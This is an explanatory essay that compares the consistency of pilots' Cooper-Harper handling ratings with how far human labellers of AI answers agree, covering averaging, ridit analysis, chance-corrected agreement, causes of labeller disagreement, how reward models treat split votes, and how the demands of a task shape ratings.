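The same thing seems to have happened in Brazil during an instrument approach with the weakened elevator. Five pilots found the workload tolerable. A sixth could control the aircraft but had to think constantly about how it would respond, and judged the workload intolerable. Turazza and colleagues concluded from the comments that this pilot perceived the workload differently but flew the same way as the others.

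An engineer could reduce such differences by discussing with pilots beforehand what counts as tolerable. But if the engineer tells them that gentle handling is acceptable, their ratings will agree better because the engineer has already answered part of the question. This is sensible when the engineer knows what the operation demands, but otherwise the disagreement is useful information.

*Decision Tree Rating Scales for Workload Estimation* describes an experimental test of the suspicion that pilots ignore the tree, using a version of the Cooper-Harper scale that measures mental workload rather than handling. A TRS-80, an early home computer, displayed one question at a time. People could not see where their answers would lead, so they could not pick a number first and then choose answers to match. Anyone who said at the end that they weren't satisfied with the rating went through the questions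 again.

If pilots normally ignored the scale's decision tree, forcing them to follow it should have changed the results. *Decision Tree Rating Scales for Workload Estimation* compared the printed scale with five new variants in two simulator experiments that deliberately varied the pilots' workload. Any advantage a variant had in detecting those differences depended on the task, and the paper recommends keeping the printed scale for general use. This is mildly reassuring about the printed scale. But the experiments tested whether ratings rise with workload, which they can do even if the pilots giving them disagree with one another.

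Harper and Cooper quote Nello Infanti, the chief test pilot at the research company Calspan, as saying that "the pilot is always right". They meant that if an observant, unbiased pilot's comment seems to make no sense, the engineer has probably not understood it. This assumption is useful because it makes the engineer investigate an odd rating before discarding it. It could also mislead, since an engineer who is sure that every difference has a reason will probably find one, even for a difference due to chance. Repeated configurations provide a check, because they show how much a pilot's ratings vary when the aircraft has not changed.

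### Is the scale at fault?

Other critics blame the scale. McDonnell complained in 1968 that ratings on the older scales did not correspond to anything an engineer could measure, and that some of the definitions were vague. As a result, engineers usually needed comments and further analysis to explain a rating. Turazza and colleagues go further and call for a tool that would remove pilots' subjectivity from the evaluation.

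Their own experiment included a possible candidate, the Quantitative Loss of Control Criteria, which count how many of several safety limits ("envelopes") an aircraft crosses during a manoeuvre. On the task that pilots rated anywhere from 2 to 7, no pilot crossed any of these limits. The criteria therefore gave the same result for every pilot, though they measure only whether the aircraft stayed within limits.

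The criteria worked less well in other tasks. During one manoeuvre with the unresponsive engine, nearly all the pilots' ratings put the aircraft in the same category of controllability, but the criteria spread the six flights evenly over three categories. In an icing task, one pilot was so overwhelmed that they stopped the manoeuvre. Most of the pilots' ratings put that task on the borderline of losing control, but the criteria classified it as normal. The criteria removed the subjectivity of ratings, but here they also failed to capture the pilot's difficulty, which was the reason for asking pilots.

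Bailey and colleagues accept that ratings are subjective, but argue that the scale's structure, training and a well-run test make them reliable enough to use. They add that a rating is only a summary of the pilot's comments. This is a fair reply to McDonnell's complaint, but it is less convincing about scatter. Turazza and colleagues briefed their pilots and controlled the conditions, yet the ratings for one task still covered most of the scale. Defenders could blame incomplete preparation whenever pilots disagreed, so it is a weak explanation here.

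### What an average hides

Suppose four pilots rate one aircraft 2, 3, 3 and 8, and rate another 4, 4, 4 and 4. Both aircraft average 4. All four pilots think the second aircraft has a minor but annoying fault that somebody should fix. Three of them are satisfied with the first aircraft as it is, but the fourth had to work considerably just to keep it under control.

An engineer who saw only the averages would treat these aircraft alike. The pilot who gave the 8 may have misunderstood the scale, or may have been the only one to fly aggressively enough to start a dangerous oscillation. The aircraft is better than its average suggests if the pilot made a mistake, which the engineer can correct, but much worse if the pilot found an oscillation. The engineer can't tell which happened from the average, but probably can from the pilot's comments.

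Equal averages also don't mean that the aircraft are equally good. The scale is ordinal, so an 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has measured by how much. If an 8 belonged at 14 on an evenly spaced scale, the first aircraft would average 5.5 and be the worse of the two. If an 8 belonged at 6, the first aircraft would average 3.5 and be the better one. Both spacings keep the scale's ten ratings in the same order, so the pilots' answers can't show which is right.

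Averaging can also produce a rating that no pilot would accept. The equal numbers of 4s and 7s given to the abruptly rolling aircraft average 5.5. Ratings of 5 and 6 are for aircraft that reach only adequate performance, yet these pilots had achieved desired performance. The average also falls in the band where deficiencies merely warrant improvement, which hides the fact that half the pilots thought improvement was required.

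Averages are also biased near the ends of the scale, as Taylor and Iliff showed with their statistical model. If pilots disagree about a superb aircraft, the harsher ones can rate it 2 or 3, but the more enthusiastic ones can't go below 1, the best rating, so the average is worse than the typical opinion. The same effect at the other end of the scale makes the average for a terrible aircraft better than the typical opinion.

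Gedeon defended averages on the grounds that they become stable with enough responses. In the poll, the average's distance from its final value shrank with the square root of the number of questionnaires, as random error does. This is good evidence that a second large group of pilots would produce nearly the same average. But a repeatable average can still combine incompatible judgments. Where Gedeon's pilots split into two groups, more questionnaires would have produced a more precise average that still fell between the groups. Similarly, a reward model trained on a very large number of choices may give an answer a stable score even though a minority of labellers had a good reason to reject it.

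### McDonnell's interval scale

McDonnell agreed that engineers were misusing ratings by averaging them, and thought the existing scales almost certainly had unequal steps. McDonnell tried to build a scale whose ratings engineers could legitimately average, rather than telling them to stop averaging.

McDonnell surveyed 65 professionals about phrases that describe how aircraft handle, using a technique from psychology called the method of successive intervals. People place each phrase in one of several categories, from unfavourable to favourable. The categories need not be equally wide, because the method calculates their widths from the answers.

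It does so by assuming that people's opinions of any one phrase follow a bell curve. If half of them place a phrase below a boundary, the centre of the curve is at that boundary. If 84 per cent place it below, the centre is one standard deviation below the boundary, because 84 per cent of a bell curve lies below the point one standard deviation above its centre. By repeating this for every phrase and boundary, the analyst can place them all on one line and measure the distances between them. A designer can then choose phrases that are equally far apart.

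This kind of scale appealed to engineers because ratings should scatter by the same amount at every point on it. The number of trials needed would then no longer depend on how good the aircraft turned out to be.

However, the respondents judged the phrases without flying an aircraft. The survey could show how far apart "good" and "fair" sound to people in the profession, but a pilot who has just fought an oscillation may not use the words in the same way. The unit of the scale is also the spread of people's opinions, so two phrases end up far apart if nearly everyone agrees which is better, even if the difference in quality is modest. Reward-model scores have this same limitation.

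In a published reply quoted by Bailey and colleagues, George Cooper said that the 1969 scale did not claim to have equal steps, and he doubted that it needed them. The main argument for equal steps was that they would permit averaging and similar calculations, and Cooper worried that people would do these indiscriminately. He preferred that engineers read the comments and find out why pilots had given significantly different ratings.

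Cooper's reply rejects McDonnell's aim without refuting his method. Cooper's objection was that a better way to average would still let engineers avoid investigating disagreements. That is persuasive when there are six pilots and the engineer can talk to all of them. It is less helpful to someone who has thousands of ratings, cannot read every comment, and must summarise the ratings somehow.

Engineers continued to do calculations with pilot ratings. Bailey and colleagues mention a 1990 reinvestigation of the interval scale and later work by Hodgkinson that associated each rating with a probability of losing control. They consider Hodgkinson's idea intuitive and useful for persuading managers that handling matters, but say that it goes beyond what an ordinal scale strictly supports. They advise caution about calculations and recommend using only methods that suit ordinal data and small samples.

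### Ridits

*Ridit Analysis for Cooper-Harper & other Ordinal Ratings for Sparse Data* (Hurwitz, 2016) proposes one such method, the ridit, which compares two sets of ratings using only their order. Hurwitz worked in the statistics office at Edwards Air Force Base, the US Air Force's main flight-test centre, and objected that people often analyse Cooper-Harper ratings with means and variances as though they were ordinary measurements. The statistician Irwin Bross introduced the ridit in 1958, and epidemiologists have used it widely.

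The analyst first chooses one set of ratings as the reference. Each point on the scale then gets a ridit, which is the share of reference ratings below that point plus half the share exactly at it. If *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on are the shares of the reference ratings at 1, 2 and so on, the ridit of rating *k* is:

*r*ₖ = *q*₁ + … + *q*ₖ₋₁ + ½*q*ₖ

The aircraft with ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 8 can serve as the reference:

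| Rating | Share of the reference ratings | Share below | Ridit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

The analyst then replaces each rating of the other aircraft with its ridit and takes the average. All four of those ratings are 4, so the average is 0.75. This is the probability that a randomly chosen rating of the other aircraft is a higher number than a randomly chosen rating of the first, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 would mean that neither aircraft tends to get higher numbers, and any set of ratings compared with itself gives exactly 0.5.

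So the ridit separates two aircraft that the mean could not. The second aircraft has the worse rating in three out of four pairings, whatever the spacing between the steps of the scale.

To test whether chance could explain the result, the analyst subtracts 0.5 from the average ridit and divides by its standard error, which is √(1/(12*m*) + 1/(12*n*)) for sets of *m* and *n* ratings. With four ratings of each aircraft, this gives 0.25 / 0.204, or about 1.2. That is below the threshold of about 1.64 for a one-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level, so these eight ratings do not establish a difference.

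However, the formula is meant for large samples, which flight tests rarely have. In Hurwitz's example, five pilots rate their fatigue at increasing g, with ten ratings at most levels. Some of the resulting confidence intervals extend below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a probability.

Hurwitz fits a beta distribution, a flexible type of smooth curve, to each set of ratings and calculates the distance between the curves. A computer then draws two samples of ten from the same curve, measures the distance between them, and repeats this 10,000 times. If chance alone often produces a distance as large as the real one, there is no evidence of a difference. When Hurwitz compared the lowest level of g with 5 g, this happened in about 79 per cent of the trials. Hurwitz concludes that the two levels have the same distribution, but that is too strong, because a test with ten ratings could easily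 miss a real difference.

The method still needs a proper test on handling ratings, because Hurwitz's flying-qualities data are synthetic. Also, ten ratings from five pilots are not ten independent opinions. If one pilot is always harsh, the calculation will count that harshness as new evidence each time it appears in the data.

Even a perfect ridit analysis would discard how much worse one rating is than another. If the fourth pilot had rated the first aircraft 5 instead of 8, the average ridit would still be 0.75, because both numbers are worse than 4. But a 5 describes a moderately objectionable aircraft, and an 8 describes one that the pilot had to struggle to control. The mean reflects that difference, but only by assuming a distance between ratings that nobody has measured, an assumption the ridit avoids. With either method, an engineer would still have to look at the individual ratings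 to notice that one pilot had been in trouble.

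## How far do people who label AI outputs agree?

Two people who compare the same pair of AI answers usually pick the same winner 60% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. Experts who spent an hour on each comparison in 2025 agreed about as often as contractors did in 2020, though the experts judged much harder material. Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement. Much of the rest seems to come from vague requests and differences in taste. Developers often discard the evidence of the disagreement before they train a reward model.

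### Correcting for luck

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two people label the same way. Some of that agreement is luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers agree on 73 per cent of comparisons, and each picks answer A half the time. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance, so kappa is 0.23 / 0.50, or 0.46. They would get this result if they shared a clear preference on 46 per cent of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. They would also get it if each had an independent 84 per cent chance of picking the better answer in every pair, so kappa alone can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

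Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the others. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use what they remember about a person, two annotators agreed on 97.75 per cent of one set of judgments. But they gave nearly every item the same label, so chance alone would have produced 97.77 per cent agreement, and kappa was −0.01. They may have disagreed about every exception, and the exceptions are often what a safety team is looking for.

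The same problem arises when comparing tasks. In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), annotators agreed 84 per cent of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, but only 72 per cent of the time on which of two answers was better. Much of that gap could be due to chance. If the annotators accepted 80 per cent of answers, they would agree on acceptability 68 per cent of the time by chance alone, and kappa would be 0.50, against about 0.44 for choosing the better answer.

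For ordinal labels, such as marks out of five, researchers often use a weighted kappa. The usual version penalises disagreements by the square of the distance between the labels, so two labels four steps apart count 16 times as heavily as two labels one step apart. The choice of measure can greatly change how much raters appear to agree. Four people rated the same 168 images for *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026). On average, two of them gave identical ratings 58 per cent of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.53. Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters that counts near misses as full disagreements, was 0.35.

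### The founding projects, 2020 to 2022

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time. On one subset, the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65 per cent on the hardest comparisons to 85 per cent for the best labellers on the easiest ones.

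On pairs that enough people had judged, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. Voting would not have helped if all the disagreement had come from pairs on which everyone was guessing at random, because the majority of three random guesses is also random. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. They also found that leaving out the labellers who agreed with them least did not improve the reward model.

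Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test, as they report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group, who had not taken the test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Screening therefore did not produce unusually high agreement, though the test also measured how well contractors recognised harmful or sensitive content.

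Agreement was lower in Anthropic's early work. Crowdworkers and researchers agreed about 63 per cent of the time, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) calls poor. The researchers had largely let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and had not selected them for agreement.

### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

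*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, reports the most impressive recent figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89. The researchers collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators, including people with science degrees and working programmers, but they calculated kappa after filtering the labels. Three to five people judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those were more than two steps apart.

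If five people give ratings of −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2, the filter keeps 1, 2 and 2, so a three-to-two split becomes a unanimous preference for the second answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the kappa of 0.89 partly to this filtering. The kappa measures how consistent the finished dataset is, not how often two of their specialists would agree.

In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the labelling company had reviewed every annotation at least twice.

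OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a test of what unfiltered experts do. It tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, in fields such as law, nursing and engineering. Experts in each occupation saw a request, its reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces and explained their ranking in detail. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with each other 71 per cent of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time.

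That 71 per cent is not directly comparable with the 73 per cent in 2020, because Patwardhan and colleagues counted a tie against a win as half an agreement. Graders who picked at random among win, tie and loss would score 56 per cent on this measure. Patwardhan and colleagues did not report a kappa, saying that their grades are ordinal, but weighted kappa exists for ordinal grades.

How researchers treat ties also matters in ordinary chatbot comparisons. In 63 per cent of the disagreements in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both people picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

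Agreement depends on the answers being judged as much as on the people judging them. The GDPval experts agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. In *HREF* (2024), agreement among 16 annotators who had passed a qualifying test ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 per cent, depending on the category of task. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of AI-written stories, reports a reliability of about 0.27 for the average of five readers' ratings, compared with 0.60 in an earlier study whose stories differed more in quality. Equally careful labellers could therefore agree less each year because the models they compare are all getting better.

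Combined judgments can be stable even when individuals disagree. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people to compare ways of placing advertisements in chatbot answers. It repeatedly split their judgments into random halves, estimated the preferences in each half separately, and found a reliability of about 0.97. Gedeon's averages for sailplanes were also stable.

### Are labellers less consistent than pilots?

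Comparing the labellers' 73 per cent agreement with the pilots' scatter of a point or two can't show which group is more reliable. Scatter measures how far apart the ratings of one aircraft are, while an agreement rate measures how often people choose the same winner, which also depends on how different the two candidates are.

A calculation using the typical standard deviation in Taylor and Iliff's simulator study, 1.3 points, shows how large this effect is. Suppose two aircraft truly differ by one point, and each pilot's errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A pilot will then rate the better aircraft higher about 71 per cent of the time, and two pilots will agree on which is better about 59 per cent of the time. If the aircraft differ by three points, they will agree about 90 per cent of the time. Real pilots would probably do better, since a pilot who is generally harsh marks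 both aircraft down, which doesn't change their order. A fair comparison between pilots and people who label AI outputs would need both groups to use the same kind of scale on items that differ by similar amounts, and no such study seems to exist.

### Why labellers disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreements between labellers in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each answer out of five. Labellers preferred different answers in 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Before any filtering, weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, was only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

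The researchers read 100 of these disagreements from each dataset and drew up a list of ten causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more disagreements from each dataset. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
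| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the model is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |

Most of these disagreements are matters of taste. Asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and neither length is wrong. Other disagreements arise because the request is ambiguous. When someone asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one answer described the server in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A labeller choosing between them is mainly guessing what the person wanted.

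Differences in values appear mostly in the rows about safety and refusals, for example over whether a model should describe acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. They are common in MultiPref and almost absent from HelpSteer2, probably because some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection meant to provoke harmful answers. The table therefore doesn't show how common value conflicts are in general.

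The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the labellers. By contrast, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected labellers' written reasons for their choices, and when a language model sorted these, only 5.9 per cent mentioned style. That analysis counted length and complexity separately from style and covered all choices, including those on which everyone agreed, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. People may also be unaware that layout influenced them, or reluctant to admit it after being told to judge substance. The 2026 study of stories supports the idea that people weigh qualities differently. Its readers often noticed the same features, but some cared more about a clear narrative and others about emotional immediacy.

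Disagreement caused by unclear instructions can look like a difference of taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could apply their own meaning consistently. Better instructions would resolve this kind of disagreement, but they can't settle whether short answers are nicer than long ones.

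Annotators agree much more after discussion, which suggests that misunderstandings and oversights contribute to disagreement. Agreement among the annotators of *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) rose from 63 to about 85 per cent after they talked, and Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other about 95 per cent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. But people also give way to confident colleagues, and neither study separates this from people changing their answers because they were shown a mistake.

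Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to test for. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included answers written for a different question, and labellers rated these lower than the proper answer over 97 per cent of the time. Attentive people can still be inconsistent. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged some pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer only 68 per cent of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much better" (74 per cent) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59 per cent). These figures are rough because they come from only 75 comparisons, but some apparent differences of taste between people may be only passing preferences.

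In existing data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They classified 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 of these the content gave no basis for a real preference, and that in 14 the person had probably applied a different standard each time. These proportions apply only to contradictory scores. About a fifth of the near-identical pairs they checked in that dataset had scores at least 15 points apart.

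They also showed that inconsistency does not simply average out. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether removing them produces a better reward model, and Stiennon and colleagues' experience gives reason to doubt that it does.

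### Agreeing on a wrong answer

High agreement would not prove that labels are right. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in AI outputs, and a different group to rate the same outputs' overall quality from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Agreement was also lowest for factual errors, which have to be looked up. It was 0.64 on a chance-corrected scale, compared with 0.94 for refusals, which are visible in the output itself.

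In a second experiment, the researchers instructed models to sound either authoritative or unsure. They then took the time to check 300 outputs carefully for each kind of error themselves, although they did not judge blind. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and missed even more when the answer sounded confident. Since a confident tone misleads most people in the same direction, it could raise agreement while making the labels less accurate.

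### What happens to the losing votes

Suppose ten labellers compare answers A and B. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the record is "A is better" whether six or all ten prefer A, and the reward model's penalty is the same in both cases. Bai and colleagues also discarded the strength of each preference, dropping comparisons at the weakest level and giving all the others equal weight.

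The developer could keep the share of votes instead. If a share *v* of labellers preferred A, and the reward model gives A a probability *p* of winning, the penalty becomes:

−[*v* ln *p* + (1 − *v*) ln(1 − *p*)]

This is smallest when *p* equals *v*. The six-to-four split therefore moves A's lead in score towards ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, while the unanimous vote increases the lead without limit. Training on all ten votes as separate examples has the same effect.

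Collecting one label per pair also preserves some of this information. If labellers would split six to four on each of 1,000 similar pairs, about 400 of the single labels will favour the less popular kind of answer, and the reward model can learn the split from them. Taking the majority vote of many labellers on each pair would remove nearly all of those 400. Majority voting makes each label more repeatable, but it also makes labellers appear to agree more than they do.

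It can even change which answer wins. Suppose ten people rank three answers:

| | Six labellers | Four labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B |
| Middle | B | C |
| Worst | C | A |

Suppose six of ten labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other four rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by six votes to four, so a reward model trained on majority choices will score A highest. A reward model trained on the individual votes will score B highest, because B wins 14 of its 20 comparisons and A wins 12. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference training implicitly follows this second rule, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Neither rule is neutral, because majority choice gives four labellers the answer they like least, while the Borda count denies the other six their favourite.

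Choosing a single winner may be a mistake when several answers are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject three AI answers to each of 107 prompts about local issues, with three people judging each prompt. In 79 per cent of cases, at least two answers had majority support. They give the example of Malaysia's independence, which can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

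The study interprets the 79 per cent as evidence of different cultural viewpoints, but the figure alone doesn't show that. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more would have had majority support in about 80 per cent of cases. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. The figure does show that picking a single winner discards many answers that most people would have been happy with.

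### Keeping the split

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that models should generally learn the distribution of people's labels instead of the most common one. The clearest measurements come from image recognition, where *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the benefit of keeping the distribution from the benefit of fresh labels. Keeping the distribution added about 1 to 7 percentage points of accuracy. One model improved by 20 points overall, but 14 of those came from the fresh labels.

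Vote shares are less useful to an ordinary reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on majority choices and others on every individual label, then tested both on new pairs. Both kinds favoured one answer about as strongly when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. The researchers also measured the probability that a model would rank a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than one people had agreed on, which is the same kind of probability as an average ridit. The ordinary models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where guessing would score 0.5.

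*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. A reward model that gives each answer one score can represent disagreement only by moving two scores closer together. It therefore can't distinguish two dull answers that nobody can choose between from two answers that each have passionate supporters.

Zhang and colleagues instead had the model predict an average and a spread for each answer, and trained it to reproduce the mix of strong preferences, slight preferences and ties. It picked the preferred answer as accurately as a standard model, about 66 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 68 per cent on HelpSteer2. Its score for identifying divisive pairs rose from 0.46 to 0.62 on MultiPref and from 0.48 to 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the distribution of marks out of five reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, but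 the models still misclassify more than a third of such cases.

They used this second version to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a test in which a model judge scores chatbots. Of the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 involved disagreement over whether to refuse, and in all 21 the judge preferred the answer that complied. A chatbot that refused such requests as a matter of policy would have scored lower, even though many labellers supported that policy.

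Comparisons alone can't determine the size of the averages and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore also ask whether each answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a higher one. For example, the bars could be set at 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of people think an answer clears the first and 16 per cent think it clears the second, and their opinions follow a bell curve, the average must be 0.5 and the spread 0.5. McDonnell used much the same reasoning to measure the distances between phrases about aircraft.

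On four datasets with divided opinions, the method improved both the reward models and the chatbots trained with them. However, the answers to the two extra questions came from other reward models and model judges, so the experiments don't show how well human labellers would answer them. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives some evidence that predicting a range of scores makes chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

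A developer should interpret a split among labellers according to its cause. If seven out of ten people prefer the shorter answer, 70 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how many others would too. But if seven out of ten independently judge a statement to be true, the chance that it is true may be much higher than 70 per cent. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found that vote shares understated how likely the majority was to be right, while more elaborate statistical models overstated it.

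## How much does a rating depend on the task?

A Cooper-Harper rating describes an aircraft doing a stated task, so a pilot can consistently give the same aircraft a 3 on one task and a 7 on another. Some faults appear only when the pilot has to be both quick and precise, so test engineers specify tasks in detail, including how quickly to fly them. People who label AI answers often have only the text of a request that someone else wrote, and they usually judge the answer by reading it rather than trying to use it.

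### When pilots supply their own task

Cooper and Harper thought that an explicit description of the required operation probably did more than anything else to make pilots' ratings objective. The description covers the control task, such as following a descent path, and the side duties that compete with it, such as talking on the radio. It also covers the weather, the light and the instruments available.

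*A Study of Relationships Between Aircraft System Performance and Pilot Ratings* (Schultz, Newell and Whitbeck, 1970) shows what can happen when a pilot adds to the task description. Five pilots flew instrument approaches in a simulator that did not move, keeping two needles centred to stay on the radio beams that lead down to a runway. They flew 14 versions of the aircraft, which differed in how the nose responded to the stick. The experimenters wanted the pilots to rate only how well they could stay on the beams, even if the nose bobbed up and down badly.

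One pilot rated a harder task, imagining a real approach in real weather that ended 200 feet above the ground with the aircraft steady enough for somebody to land it by eye. The aircraft had to be able to do this thousands of times, and the pilot had to be willing to sit in the back while the airline's least competent pilot flew it. The pilot considered an approach unacceptable if the aircraft was wobbling, even with the needles centred. If the pilot could not steady the aircraft at all, the aircraft got a 10, even when it was in no danger of falling out of the sky.

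Both tasks are reasonable, but a 10 from this pilot means that the aircraft could not arrive steadily, while a 10 from a pilot who accepted the experimenters' task would mean that it could not stay on the beams under control. Averaging the two would combine ratings of different tasks.

Schultz and colleagues found no correlation between the ratings and the size of the errors in following the descent path, so the engineers could not have worked out the ratings from those errors either. Pilots followed the path more closely in the versions that handled badly because they were afraid of losing control. They let the versions that handled well drift because they could easily bring them back.

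### Task bandwidth

Bailey and colleagues use "task bandwidth" to mean how much a task demands of the pilot and aircraft, which depends on the precision required and the time allowed. A pilot who has ten seconds to line up within 10 feet of a mark must make larger and faster control movements than one who has a minute, or who only has to get within 50 feet.

The offset landing shows how much time matters. The pilot has to move the aircraft about 250 feet sideways before touching down, and does so by banking. Suppose the pilot banks towards the runway for half the time, to pick up sideways speed, and away from it for the other half, to lose that speed again. To cover a distance *d* in a time *T*, the aircraft needs a sideways acceleration of

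*a* = 4*d* / *T*²

Halving the time quadruples the acceleration needed. If we ignore the time the aircraft takes to roll, a pilot who spends 15 seconds on the sidestep needs about 8 degrees of bank, and a pilot who spends 10 seconds needs about 17. At the halfway point, the first pilot has to roll through 16 degrees to reverse the bank, and the second through 34.

Now suppose the aircraft responds to the stick a quarter of a second late. The gentle pilot, rolling at 5 degrees a second, overshoots by about 1 degree and may not notice. The brisk pilot, rolling at 20 degrees a second, overshoots by 5 degrees while nearing the ground. The brisk pilot's correction also takes effect late, which can start a pilot-induced oscillation. Both pilots may touch down on the same spot, but the gentle one could honestly rate the aircraft a 3 and the brisk one a 6 or worse.

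One of the pilots in the 1970 simulator described this. The pilot used smooth, gentle inputs to avoid starting an oscillation, and most of the time could have mistaken a poorly damped aircraft for a well damped one. The fault became obvious only in the last few seconds of the last run, when the approach started to go wrong and the pilot had to move the stick aggressively. The pilot thought flying near the end of the approach was more representative, because further out there was time for "all sorts of tricks".

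Landing has a natural time limit because the aircraft approaches at a set speed. Other tasks need an artificial one. In air-to-air refuelling, test engineers specify how fast the aircraft should close on the tanker. Otherwise, the pilot of an aircraft that handles badly may slow down or stop closing to keep it under control.

The precision a task requires also needs to be chosen carefully. In one kind of mid-air refuelling, the pilot flies a probe into a basket that the tanker trails on a hose, and even in a bad aircraft the pilot may succeed with a "lucky stab". So engineers sometimes ask the pilot to hold position behind the basket and touch it at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, which is much harder to do by luck.

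The best evidence that the task changes ratings comes from having the same pilots fly the same aircraft on different courses. In *The Effects of Pilot Stress Factors on Handling Quality Assessments*, Pausder and Gerdes (1982) had three pilots fly two helicopters through three slalom courses at 60 knots. Two of the courses used six ground markers 300 metres apart and differed only in flying height (100 feet and 30 feet). The third had two real obstacles, each 10 metres high, and the pilots had to stay on the centreline as long as they could before swerving round each one.

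Recordings of the helicopters' motion confirmed that the third course required faster and more energetic rolling. The pilots rated the UH-1D well below the more agile BO 105. They also disagreed more about the UH-1D, particularly on the course with real obstacles. So a demanding task can reveal a difference between two aircraft and also increase disagreement between pilots. Pausder and Gerdes suggested that differences in skill and experience mattered more when the task was hard. This is plausible but not well established, because the study had only three pilots.

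A harder task isn't always a better test. In an exercise called Handling Qualities During Tracking, the pilot tries to eliminate every error, however small, without making any allowance for the aircraft's faults. The pilot's inputs come close to a limit cycle, an oscillation that keeps itself going. The exercise can uncover hidden faults, but few aircraft would look good if pilots demanded perfection. The exercise also has no desired or adequate standard of performance, and Bailey and colleagues note that Cooper-Harper ratings are not recommended for it.

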